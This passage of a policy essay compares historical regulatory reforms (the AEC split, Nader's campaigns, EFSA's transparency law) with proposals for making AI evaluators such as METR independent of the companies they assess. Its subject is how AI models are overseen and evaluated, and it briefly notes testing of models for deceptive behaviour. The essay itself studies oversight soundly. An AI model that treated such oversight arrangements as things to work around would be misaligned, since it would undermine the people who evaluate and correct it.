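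The AEC tried two remedies before Congress acted. In June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radiation releases by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders to see the AEC as a "referee serving the public interest" and to fight their own political battles. Many environmentalists liked the speech, but the disputes continued.

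In 1974 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by then that separate agencies should do the two jobs. They had different reasons. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. The critics got their reform partly because people who disagreed with them about nuclear power also supported it.

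The regulators don't seem to have lost their expertise in the split. The NRC took over the same licensing and rule-making, but its safety decisions were now final, and it didn't answer to commissioners who were also responsible for developing the industry. In January 1979 it withdrew its full endorsement of the summary of a study, begun under the AEC, that had found the risks of nuclear power very small. Atomic Insights, a website about nuclear energy, credits the NRC with a strong technical and legal staff.

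It is harder to say whether the split restored trust. The NRC (2014) claims that separating the regulator from the promoter helped ensure "credible oversight". But in March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Government and industry experts contradicted each other about the danger, thousands of people left their homes, and the NRC's credibility suffered badly. Any trust gained from the split would be hard to detect after that.

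The NRC has lasted. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history of the AEC's split, ends in the early 1980s, when both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of efforts to reform the NRC, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s and a recent executive order by President Trump. Much of the recent pressure has come from people who think the NRC is too slow and cautious, the opposite of the complaint against the AEC.

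### Ralph Nader and the agencies his movement won

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, became famous in 1965 for a book about dangerous cars. Even then, the historian Paul Sabin notes in *How Liberals Can Attack From the Left — and Win*, Nader blamed the federal government for road deaths. His campaigning helped lead Congress to create federal regulators for car safety in 1966, workplaces in 1970 and consumer products in 1972.

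The movement soon turned to the regulators. From the late 1960s, teams of students and young lawyers known as Nader's Raiders investigated federal agencies and often concluded that the agencies served the industries they were supposed to regulate. In 1977 Nader even called for the resignation of Joan Claybrook, a former colleague who had become head of the car safety agency, because it was giving carmakers years to install airbags or automatic seat belts.

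The attacks improved at least one agency. A 1969 report by the Raiders described the Federal Trade Commission as idle and full of political appointees. A panel of the American Bar Association reached similar conclusions, and the commission then hired stronger staff and became much more active. Businesses complained about its new rules, and in 1980 Congress limited its powers. Car safety improved as well. Deaths per mile driven fell by about 40% between 1966 and 1980, although lower speed limits and better roads also helped.

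Sabin thinks the movement did lasting damage all the same. In *Public Citizens* (2021), he argues roughly as follows:

1. From the 1930s, American liberals trusted the federal government to serve the public by working with business and labor.
2. Nader and the environmental movement argued that this partnership had let industries take over the agencies.
3. They set up groups outside government to sue the agencies and expose their failures.
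4. Americans heard a great deal about what was wrong with government from people who wanted more regulation, and few people were left to defend it.
5. Conservatives who wanted less regulation benefited.

In *Who Killed Big Government?*, a conversation between Sabin and James Surowiecki, Surowiecki says Sabin's book argues that the most potent attacks on the postwar liberal order came from the left. The French review *Des mobilisations à la dérégulation* (Tomás Rangil, 2022) goes as far as saying that the campaigns led to deregulation.

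The inequality from the earlier section on demand for regulation shows how this could happen. Nader first persuaded people that many companies were dangerous, which raises demand for regulation. He then persuaded them that many regulators served those companies, which lowers that demand.

The timing fits Sabin's argument. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, about three-quarters of Americans said in 1964 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By 1980 only about a quarter did. In 1978 the House of Representatives, despite its large Democratic majority, rejected a proposed consumer protection agency that Nader had wanted for years.

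But both have other explanations. The Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and high inflation all came between the two surveys, and business groups lobbied hard against the consumer agency. The NRC's history attributes part of the AEC's trouble to a general disillusionment with government, caused largely by the war. It describes a student who, after hearing a government radiation expert debate a critic of the AEC, said the expert "sounds good, but we can't believe him" because he worked for the government.

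Levine (2022), in *Beyond “Big Government”*, praises Sabin's book but argues that it blames liberals too heavily and overlooks much of what made the movement intellectually distinctive and politically vulnerable. Grossmann, in *How the Left and Right Undermined Trust in Government*, gives a good reason to spread the blame more widely. Republicans from Barry Goldwater to Trump have used distrust of government to advance conservatism, and Grossmann credits them with perfecting the argument that special interests had captured the government.

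Deregulation is also a poor measure of the damage, because Nader wanted some of it. He thought government control of airline fares protected airlines from competition, and Congress began to lift those controls in 1978, as he had asked. He wanted to keep and strengthen safety regulation, but a voter who has heard for ten years that agencies serve industry may not make that distinction.

If Nader's Raiders were right about an agency, people who trusted it less afterward had become better informed. Sabin is most convincing on how few defenders the agencies had. Nader's followers had good reasons to criticize the agencies but gave the public few reasons to keep them. Sabin's argument is less convincing as an explanation of the whole fall in trust, because the Vietnam War and Watergate would have caused much of it without Nader.

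### Glyphosate and the European food safety authority

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, long sold by the American company Monsanto. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had considered different evidence. EFSA used unpublished studies from manufacturers that outside scientists couldn't check.

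Campaigners responded with a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gets a million valid signatures, and more than a million people signed it. The campaigners asked for a ban on glyphosate, targets to reduce pesticide use, and safety assessments based only on published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of companies. The last demand was about how EFSA worked and didn't depend on whether glyphosate causes cancer. *A new EU law for more transparency in the food chain*, from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites credible accusations that industry had ghostwritten research and argues that secrecy was undermining both the quality of the assessments and the public's trust.

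The Commission refused to propose a ban, but in April 2018 it proposed a transparency law. The EU adopted it in June 2019 as Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which took effect on 27 March 2021. The law requires EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, except for some confidential details. Companies must also register new studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result.

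Companies still commission and pay for most of the studies. Greens/EFA complained that the Commission's answer to the initiative "does not deliver", but welcomed Parliament's approval of the law as a step toward decisions that outsiders could verify. Ní Chearnaigh (2021), in *Piecemeal Transparency*, also traces the law to the glyphosate initiative and the pressure on EFSA. The European Commission (2021) planned an online celebration with the initiative's organizers when the law took effect. The organizers had won part of their demands on evidence, but in 2023 the EU approved glyphosate for another ten years.

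The reform kept EFSA's scientists in place and gave other scientists more material for checking their work. It is too early to tell whether this has made EFSA's assessments more accurate. Its effect on trust should be easier to measure, because the EU regularly asks people whom they trust for information on food risks. The table shows the percentage of respondents who trusted each source. The figures come from EFSA's *Europeans on today’s food issues* (2019), the Eurobarometer survey *Food safety in the EU* (2022) and its 2025 edition.

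| Source of information | April 2019 | Spring 2022 | Spring 2025 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | 58 | 66 | 69 | +11 |
| National authorities | 60 | 66 | 70 | +10 |
| Food industries | 36 | 45 | 49 | +13 |
| Consumer organizations | 79 | 82 | 82 | +3 |
| Journalists | 50 | 49 | 52 | +2 |

Trust in EU institutions rose by 11 points, but the law may not be the reason, because trust in the food industry rose by 13. If people had come to trust EFSA more because companies' studies were published, trust in EU institutions should have risen more than trust in the industry, unless the law made both look better. Something else may have raised trust in both, perhaps the pandemic. Eight of the 11 points also came by spring 2022, when the law had applied for only a year, which is too early for a slow effect.

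These surveys also asked about "EU institutions", not EFSA by name. An earlier survey did name EFSA, and FoodNavigator's *European consumers deliver verdict on food risks* (2010) reported that almost two-thirds of Europeans had confidence in information from it and national food safety bodies. That question was too different to include in the table. Many people may not know that EFSA exists. In 2022, 61% agreed that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice on food safety, 15% disagreed and 24% didn't know. The share who agreed had risen to 68% by 2025.

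The law did little to reduce public worry about pesticides. Pesticide residues were among the main food worries of 39% of respondents in 2019, 40% in 2022 and 39% in 2025, though the later surveys asked only people who had heard of at least one food safety topic. People also still cared who paid for research. In 2025, 84% of Europeans trusted scientists at universities and publicly funded organizations for information on food risks, while 66% trusted scientists at industrial or privately funded organizations. In Germany, only 47% trusted the latter group.

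The surveys offer some evidence that an attack on a regulator doesn't always cause a lasting loss of public trust. A campaign with more than a million supporters accused EFSA of relying on secret industry evidence, but trust in EU institutions on food risks was no lower in 2019 than in 2010, according to EFSA. Nobody ran the survey at the height of the dispute, so trust may have fallen temporarily between those years.

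### What may separate repair from lasting damage

The table compares the cases on the four questions, and adds who supplied the critics' expertise.

| | Atomic Energy Commission | Agencies Nader attacked | European Food Safety Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | It both promoted and policed nuclear power | They served the industries they regulated | It relied on companies' secret studies |
| Critics' experts | Physicists and radiation scientists, some of them insiders | Mostly lawyers and students | Outside scientists, with support from the WHO's cancer agency |
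| Reform | Congress split the agency | Better staff at some agencies, but no single answer to the charge | EFSA must publish the studies, but companies still pay for them |
| Competence | Kept, with more independence | Improved at the Federal Trade Commission, which later lost powers | Kept, with more outside checking |
| Trust | Unclear because of Three Mile Island | Fell for government as a whole, for many reasons | Rose, but so did trust in the food industry |

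These three cases can suggest which conditions help a regulator recover, but they can't prove it. If four conditions matter, and each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The two American campaigns happened in the same years, and Nader campaigned against nuclear power as well, so they are hardly separate tests. All three cases are well known because they changed something. A fair test would include campaigns that failed, and would measure trust in each regulator by name before and after the campaign.

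With that warning, the first condition is a specific charge about how the regulator is set up. People who objected to one agency both promoting and policing nuclear power had less to object to once Congress split it. No similar change would satisfy people who believed that agencies in general serve industry, and even putting one of Nader's own colleagues in charge didn't satisfy him. The complaint that a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic is similarly specific, unlike Bass's complaint that the whole field is one network selling a problem.

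Rival experts seem to help because they can turn general suspicion into a question that evidence can answer, such as whether water would reach a reactor's core. But they don't guarantee a good result. Gofman and Tamplin had excellent credentials but probably exaggerated the danger, and some of Kennedy's replacement vaccine advisers had credentials too. The AEC's critics had to defend their claims in hearings where the other side could question them, and that probably mattered as much as their qualifications.

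The reform also has to address the complaint in a way that outsiders can see. Cutting permitted radiation a hundredfold was a much bigger safety concession than reorganizing an agency, but it didn't satisfy critics who thought the AEC wouldn't enforce the limits. Anyone could see that the NRC, unlike the AEC, had no duty to promote the industry. The European law addresses the complaint about secrecy just as visibly but does almost nothing about industry funding, so critics will probably raise that complaint against EFSA again.

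Finally, the nuclear and European reforms kept most of the experts but changed what they were responsible for or what they had to publish, whereas Kennedy removed the experts. This may be the most important difference, though it is easy to pick out in hindsight.

The closest American parallel to the AEC today is probably the federal AI testing center rather than METR. The center has "Innovation" in its name and belongs to a department whose main job is to promote American business. Critics could object to combining promotion with testing without accusing any of the center's scientists of bad faith. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could also support separating the two jobs, as both sides did with nuclear power in 1974.

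## How AI oversight bodies can earn trust from people who distrust AI companies

When critics complained that one agency both promoted and policed nuclear power, the obvious remedy was to split it. Complaints about AI evaluators need several smaller remedies, because they concern who pays the evaluators, who can end their access, who controls what they publish, where else they work and whether anyone has to act on their findings. There is fairly good evidence on which rules make inspectors more honest, but much less on whether voters notice, and the experiments on food research described earlier suggest that many don't. The rules are still worth having, because an overseer that gains trust without deserving it will probably lose it in the first scandal.

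### The rules evaluators have written for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations that includes METR, has published two sets of rules. The first, AEF-1, is a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, published in December 2025. Evaluators that follow it must confirm that the company had no organizational or financial control over them and disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit that also evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

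The second is an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people had signed by 18 September. They want every leading AI company to host evaluators, with at least these conditions:

- No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator, or does other significant business with it.
- The evaluator's pay doesn't depend on what it finds.
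- The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
- Each company hosts several evaluators, who are free to say where they disagree.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings and the terms of their access.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic, so it seems to fail the first condition.

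After Bak-Coleman's first post about the forum's funders, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He then wrote a second post about its loopholes. He complains that the standard is about 19 pages long but ignores what medicine has learned about conflicts of interest, while the policy many medical journals follow takes about a page.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Bak-Coleman thinks the idea is also borrowed from the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at nuclear plants. The table compares these arrangements in the United States.

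| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Inspectors at nuclear plants | Examiners at large national banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus free tokens from AI companies | Anthropic | Plant owners, through compulsory fees | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| Who can end access | Anthropic | Anthropic | The government | The government |
| What the public sees | Reports, after redactions | Less than METR may publish | Inspection reports | Very little about any one bank |
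| Power over the company | None | None | The regulator can shut the plant | The regulator can fine the bank or restrict its business |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but it has none of the examiner's authority.

### Who pays

People who distrust AI companies are likely to suspect that evaluators go easy on whoever pays them. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

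Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually over the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

AI companies could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the evaluators. Anthropic has said it would prefer something like this to paying Accenture directly. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

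The forum's letter is weaker on this point than the Gujarat reform. It rules out pay that depends on the findings, but a company could pay a fixed fee and then not renew the contract of an evaluator that embarrassed it, so the evaluator would have much the same reason to be lenient.

A common fund would also prevent companies from picking the evaluators they think most competent, and critics would soon ask who chose the fund's managers. Compulsory fees don't end suspicion either. Drug companies can't withhold their fees to punish the FDA for a decision, yet Kennedy still argued that drug companies controlled the agency.

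An evaluator funded by donations can avoid taking money from the company it evaluates, but its donors may own stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows donors to keep such stakes undisclosed. Whether or not METR's funders have them, evaluators could ask large donors to declare their stakes and then publish the answers. The rule would need a threshold, because almost any foundation with an ordinary investment fund owns some Microsoft or Google shares. A donor with a tenth of its wealth in one AI company is a more serious concern.

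METR also receives some public money, and it lists Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, among its supporters. Public money dilutes the influence of private donors, but it won't reassure people who distrust governments as much as they distrust companies.

### Who can end the evaluators' access

An evaluator may soften its report if it wants the company to invite it back. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a story in which the doll Raggedy Andy evaluates his sister Ann's AI company and writes a favorable report because he worries that he will never be asked again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this problem, and he is right that a checklist filled in by an evaluator can't control whom a company invites next year.

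Voluntary access can also turn out narrower than promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

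An AI company and its evaluator could agree by contract to follow the rule that applies when a company listed on an American stock exchange dismisses its auditor. The company must announce the dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Such a contract would have ruled out the unannounced exits that METR allowed in its spring project.

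Some companies might refuse to take part under stricter rules, and the spring pilot might have had fewer than four participants. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that later assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

Hosting several evaluators, as the letter recommends, would make it harder to silence them all. But a company that chooses its evaluators can favor the most lenient ones. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that when a third large agency began competing to rate companies' debt, ratings became more generous and less informative. Having several evaluators is therefore safer if someone other than the company picks them.

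### Who may edit or block a report

Favorable reports about a company are weak evidence if the company can block unfavorable ones. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by setting up three levels of access, which 春夏冬 (2026) describes in detail in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

1. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish.
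2. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.
3. The highest level has the same publishing rules but gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. Only METR has reached it.

Even at the highest level, Anthropic has the final say on whether information belongs in a protected category. METR's embedded team also works under an enforceable contract and stays separate from the rest of the organization. Anthropic normally withholds the internal design of its models because evaluators also work with rival companies and could leak it by accident. These limits are reasonable protection against leaks, but they mean fewer people can check the team's work.

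The November assessment shows how much a reviewer with access can reveal that redaction would otherwise hide. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version of the report. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outside reader, the public would not have learned that the private report expressed more uncertainty than the public one.

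METR wrote that because of the redactions, readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the withheld details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

This defense is somewhat persuasive even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, since anyone who fears fast AI development shouldn't want a public guide to making it faster. Its weakness is that the company being assessed decides which secrets qualify. At the NRC, a nuclear company can ask to keep a document confidential, but the regulator decides whether its reasons are good enough. The European Union's food safety reform works similarly. An AI company and an evaluator could send disputed redactions to an arbitrator they both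 accept, though this would take some time and add one more person who might leak the secrets.

Publishing more could also make companies less frank in private. The US telecommunications agency NTIA calls independence "crucial to sustain public trust" in evaluations, but warns that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. For example, an engineer may not write a memo if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. This is a good reason to protect early drafts and individual employees, but not to withhold a company's final estimate of its own risk.

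Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge their work, and thinks METR came close to doing this in its report on an incident involving Hugging Face. However, METR did not publish the prompts or code it used.

### Jobs, shares and the shortage of experts

Anthropic's definition of independence bars evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially or operationally. The rule on shares is easy to follow, but the rule on dependence is harder. METR, for example, uses free tokens from Anthropic and needs the company's permission to work there. If the dependence rule is interpreted strictly, no evaluator that works by invitation could meet it.

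Bak-Coleman's best objection to AEF-1 is that its checklist covers only current jobs at the company or its direct competitors, so it misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. He gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to its published account of GPT-4o and later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated the model. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

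Overseers' future jobs may matter more than their past ones. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners approved more patents for the firms that later hired them. Under American law, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their post before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. Evaluators and AI companies could agree to the same rule without waiting for Congress.

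Strict employment rules would shrink an already small field, and a one-year ban makes an evaluator's job less attractive to someone with an offer from Anthropic. Friendships are even harder to regulate. Gyges borrows a standard from accounting that generally rules out auditors who have lived with or dated the people they audit, and this standard might exclude much of the field.

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example, who tested 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, is an expert with industry ties. Suppose also that a group of newcomers with no such ties but less skill tests the same models, and passes 70 of the safe ones and 40 of the unsafe ones. A model the newcomers pass then has a 64% chance of being safe (70 out of 110).

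When an honest expert passes a model, the chance that it is safe is 82%, which is higher than when the newcomers pass it. But a voter who thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert passes everything should put the figure at only 61%, slightly below the newcomers'. The two figures are equal when the voter puts that chance at about 42%. When the expert fails a model, the chance that it is safe is 11%, compared with 33% when the newcomers fail it, and the voter's suspicion doesn't change the expert's figure. Experts with industry ties are therefore most useful for finding problems, and people without such ties are most useful for giving reassurance.

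Medicine already divides the work roughly this way. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a relevant drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The rules also cover ties to competing companies. AEF-1 doesn't forbid such ties but requires evaluators to disclose them in some cases. An AI evaluator could let a company's former employees search for flaws in its models and leave the final judgment to others.

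Oversight bodies could take some steps without losing much expertise. AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose jobs and consulting from the previous four years, as well as any current job negotiations. METR could move out of the research center it shares with some AI company staff. Anyone could see that it had moved, though this wouldn't end friendships between the two staffs.

### Legal powers

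People may suspect that evaluations are for show if the evaluators have no legal powers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Cotra doubts that this is possible yet, because the companies' claims are too vague to test, and thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. A law could help by requiring companies to make claims precise enough to test.

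Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have the kind of access that evaluators embedded in AI companies want. Federal rules require nuclear plants to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and to let them arrive unannounced. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down.

Legal powers don't guarantee vigilance, though. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's on-site inspectors hadn't caught it. Similarly, in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, wrote a confidential report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that described its supervisors as too deferential to the banks they worked inside.

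People who share an office tend to start seeing things the same way, whoever pays them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, usually to seven years. AI evaluators could rotate much more often, since AI companies change faster than nuclear plants, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

The larger drawback of legal powers in the United States is political control. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of any AI agency with the power to enforce rules. Giving the work to government staff may also do little for public trust, since British adults in the King's College London survey trusted government scientists only somewhat more than company ones.

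A law could instead guarantee access for outside evaluators and leave enforcement to the government. The EU's AI Act already has a similar provision. It lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the company can't refuse. Because the experts work elsewhere, a government that dislikes their findings can stop using them but can't fire them.

### Admitting doubt and disclosing conflicts

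Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a number, such as an unemployment figure, reduced trust only slightly or not at all. Vague verbal warnings that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust a little more.

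METR mostly followed the better practice in its November assessment. It estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but wrote that 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have been surprising. Including those figures probably reduced trust in METR very little, and it makes METR harder to accuse of false confidence if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

Admitting bad news seems to increase trust even when it hurts the immediate goal. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. People who read an open account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs without making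 people more willing to take the vaccine.

AI companies that hope evaluators will calm the public may dislike this result, but it is encouraging for evaluators, whose job isn't to persuade anyone to use the model. However, the participants read about vaccines, and most had no particular reason to think the health authorities worked for the manufacturer.

In the coin-jar experiment described earlier, disclosing a conflict of interest made biased advisers exaggerate more. But *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, those who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down more often, so that they could report having none. Disclosure rules for AI evaluators may therefore do the most good before an assessment begins, while a researcher can still put off a job interview or leave the team.

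### Giving citizens a part in oversight

Better rules on money and publication address doubts about evaluators' honesty, but they do little to reassure people who think evaluators are honest but worried about the wrong things. Some reformers would therefore bring in citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations.

People who are angry at elites tend to support citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries. Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political ability and hostile views of political elites. People were also more supportive when they expected the assembly to recommend what they wanted.

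An AI populist who wants a ban might welcome an assembly but stop supporting it if it endorses licensing instead. The survey measured support for assemblies in principle, so it can't show that an actual assembly would make populists trust an overseer.

People may also trust an oversight body more if its members seem like them. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (Pow, van Dijk and Marien, 2020) found that people who thought the members of a citizens' assembly in Northern Ireland were like them considered the assembly more legitimate. An assembly of nurses, drivers and retired teachers would have this advantage over METR's staff.

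Governments can waste this advantage by ignoring an assembly's proposals. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate assembly "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the assembly's members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. An AI company that held an assembly for publicity would probably do worse.

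A more modest option is to give lay people permanent seats on the oversight body. Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses research on human embryos, must have a chair from outside medicine and embryo research, and doctors and researchers must be a minority of its members. There is little direct evidence that this has raised public trust, but it does put non-experts in charge of questions that expertise can't settle, such as which kinds of research are acceptable.

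Citizens can say how much risk is acceptable, whether evaluators should examine effects on jobs as well as catastrophes, and whether a company's secrecy justifies the loss of public evidence, though they can't judge whether METR measured a model's abilities correctly. Lay members of oversight bodies would add cost and delay, and some would arrive with strong opinions about AI. If they also had to vote on technical findings, they could make evaluations less accurate and therefore less useful.

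### What campaigners could say

Campaigners influence how people see evaluators, whatever the evaluators do. Campaigners who say "the companies are checking themselves" are objecting to an arrangement, and the natural remedy is an independent check. But someone who believes the similar-sounding complaint that "the experts are bought" distrusts the experts themselves, and so has no reason to want more of them.

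There seem to be no published experiments on either slogan. Merkley's experiment gives some reason to fear the second one more, because the populist rhetoric in it did harm without ever mentioning experts, and an open attack on them would probably do at least as much.

The first message is accurate when a company tests its own model and announces that it is safe, but it is unfair to METR, which controls its own methods and conclusions. A company could also answer it by hiring a friendly consultant. A better slogan for Anthropic's current arrangement would be "Anthropic decides what its inspectors can show you". It is true and short enough for a placard, and Anthropic could resolve the complaint by letting someone else make the final decision on redactions.

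Campaigners can criticize an evaluator with a conflict of interest by naming the person or organization, describing the conflict and saying what would fix it. For example, "A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic" is fair criticism, and a rule against such talks would address it. "The experts are bought" uses one case to accuse everyone in the field, including the people a future regulator would need to hire. That slogan may well get more attention online, so a campaign should test its effects before using it.

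### How to tell whether a campaign is lowering trust in overseers

Ordinary polls can't answer this, because they usually ask about experts in general or AI companies in general. A campaign could instead show randomly chosen people one of the two slogans, or neither, and then ask all of them questions like these:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| How much do you trust AI companies to be honest about the dangers of their models? | Whether the message works against its intended target |
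| A group tests an AI model and reports that it is safe. The company paid the group and could block the report. Would you believe it? | Belief in an evaluator the company controls |
| The same, but the company neither paid the group nor could block the report. Would you believe it? | Belief in an independent evaluator |
| The independent group reports that the model is dangerous. Would you believe it? | Whether people still listen to warnings |
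| Are the people who test AI models on the side of people like you? | Whether people think evaluators mean well |
| Should independent experts approve or reject each model, or should the law ban all models above a certain size? | Whether people still want expert judgment |

Every survey question needs a "don't know" option, and researchers should report those answers separately. Most people have never thought about AI evaluators, so a campaign could do damage by making people with no opinion distrustful.

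The second and third questions are the most informative as a pair. Suppose the results looked like this, with invented figures for the percentage who would believe a reassuring report:

| Message people saw | Company-controlled evaluator | Independent evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| "The companies are checking themselves" | 30 | 59 | 29 |
| "The experts are bought" | 30 | 42 | 12 |

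Both slogans reduce belief in the company-controlled evaluator by 15 points, which many campaigners would consider a success. But the first slogan helps people tell a controlled evaluator from an independent one, while the second mostly makes them distrust both. If the second also reduced belief in warnings, it would hurt the campaign's cause, because the public would be less likely to listen when an evaluator found a danger.

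The experiment needs about 1,500 people in each of its three groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, so a typical national poll of 1,000 people is too small. The researchers should also ask the same people again a few weeks later, since many effects of reading a slogan fade quickly.

An experiment can't show the effects of a real campaign, in which people see a message many times and hear replies to it. To measure those effects, pollsters could survey the same people before and after an advertising campaign, both in places where the advertisements ran and in similar places where they didn't. They should ask about METR and the federal AI testing center by name, after asking whether people have heard of them. If trust in companies falls in the places with advertisements but trust in the named overseers doesn't, the campaign probably isn't harming the overseers.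 If both fall, the campaigners should change their message, unless people have learned something true about the overseers that justifies their distrust.
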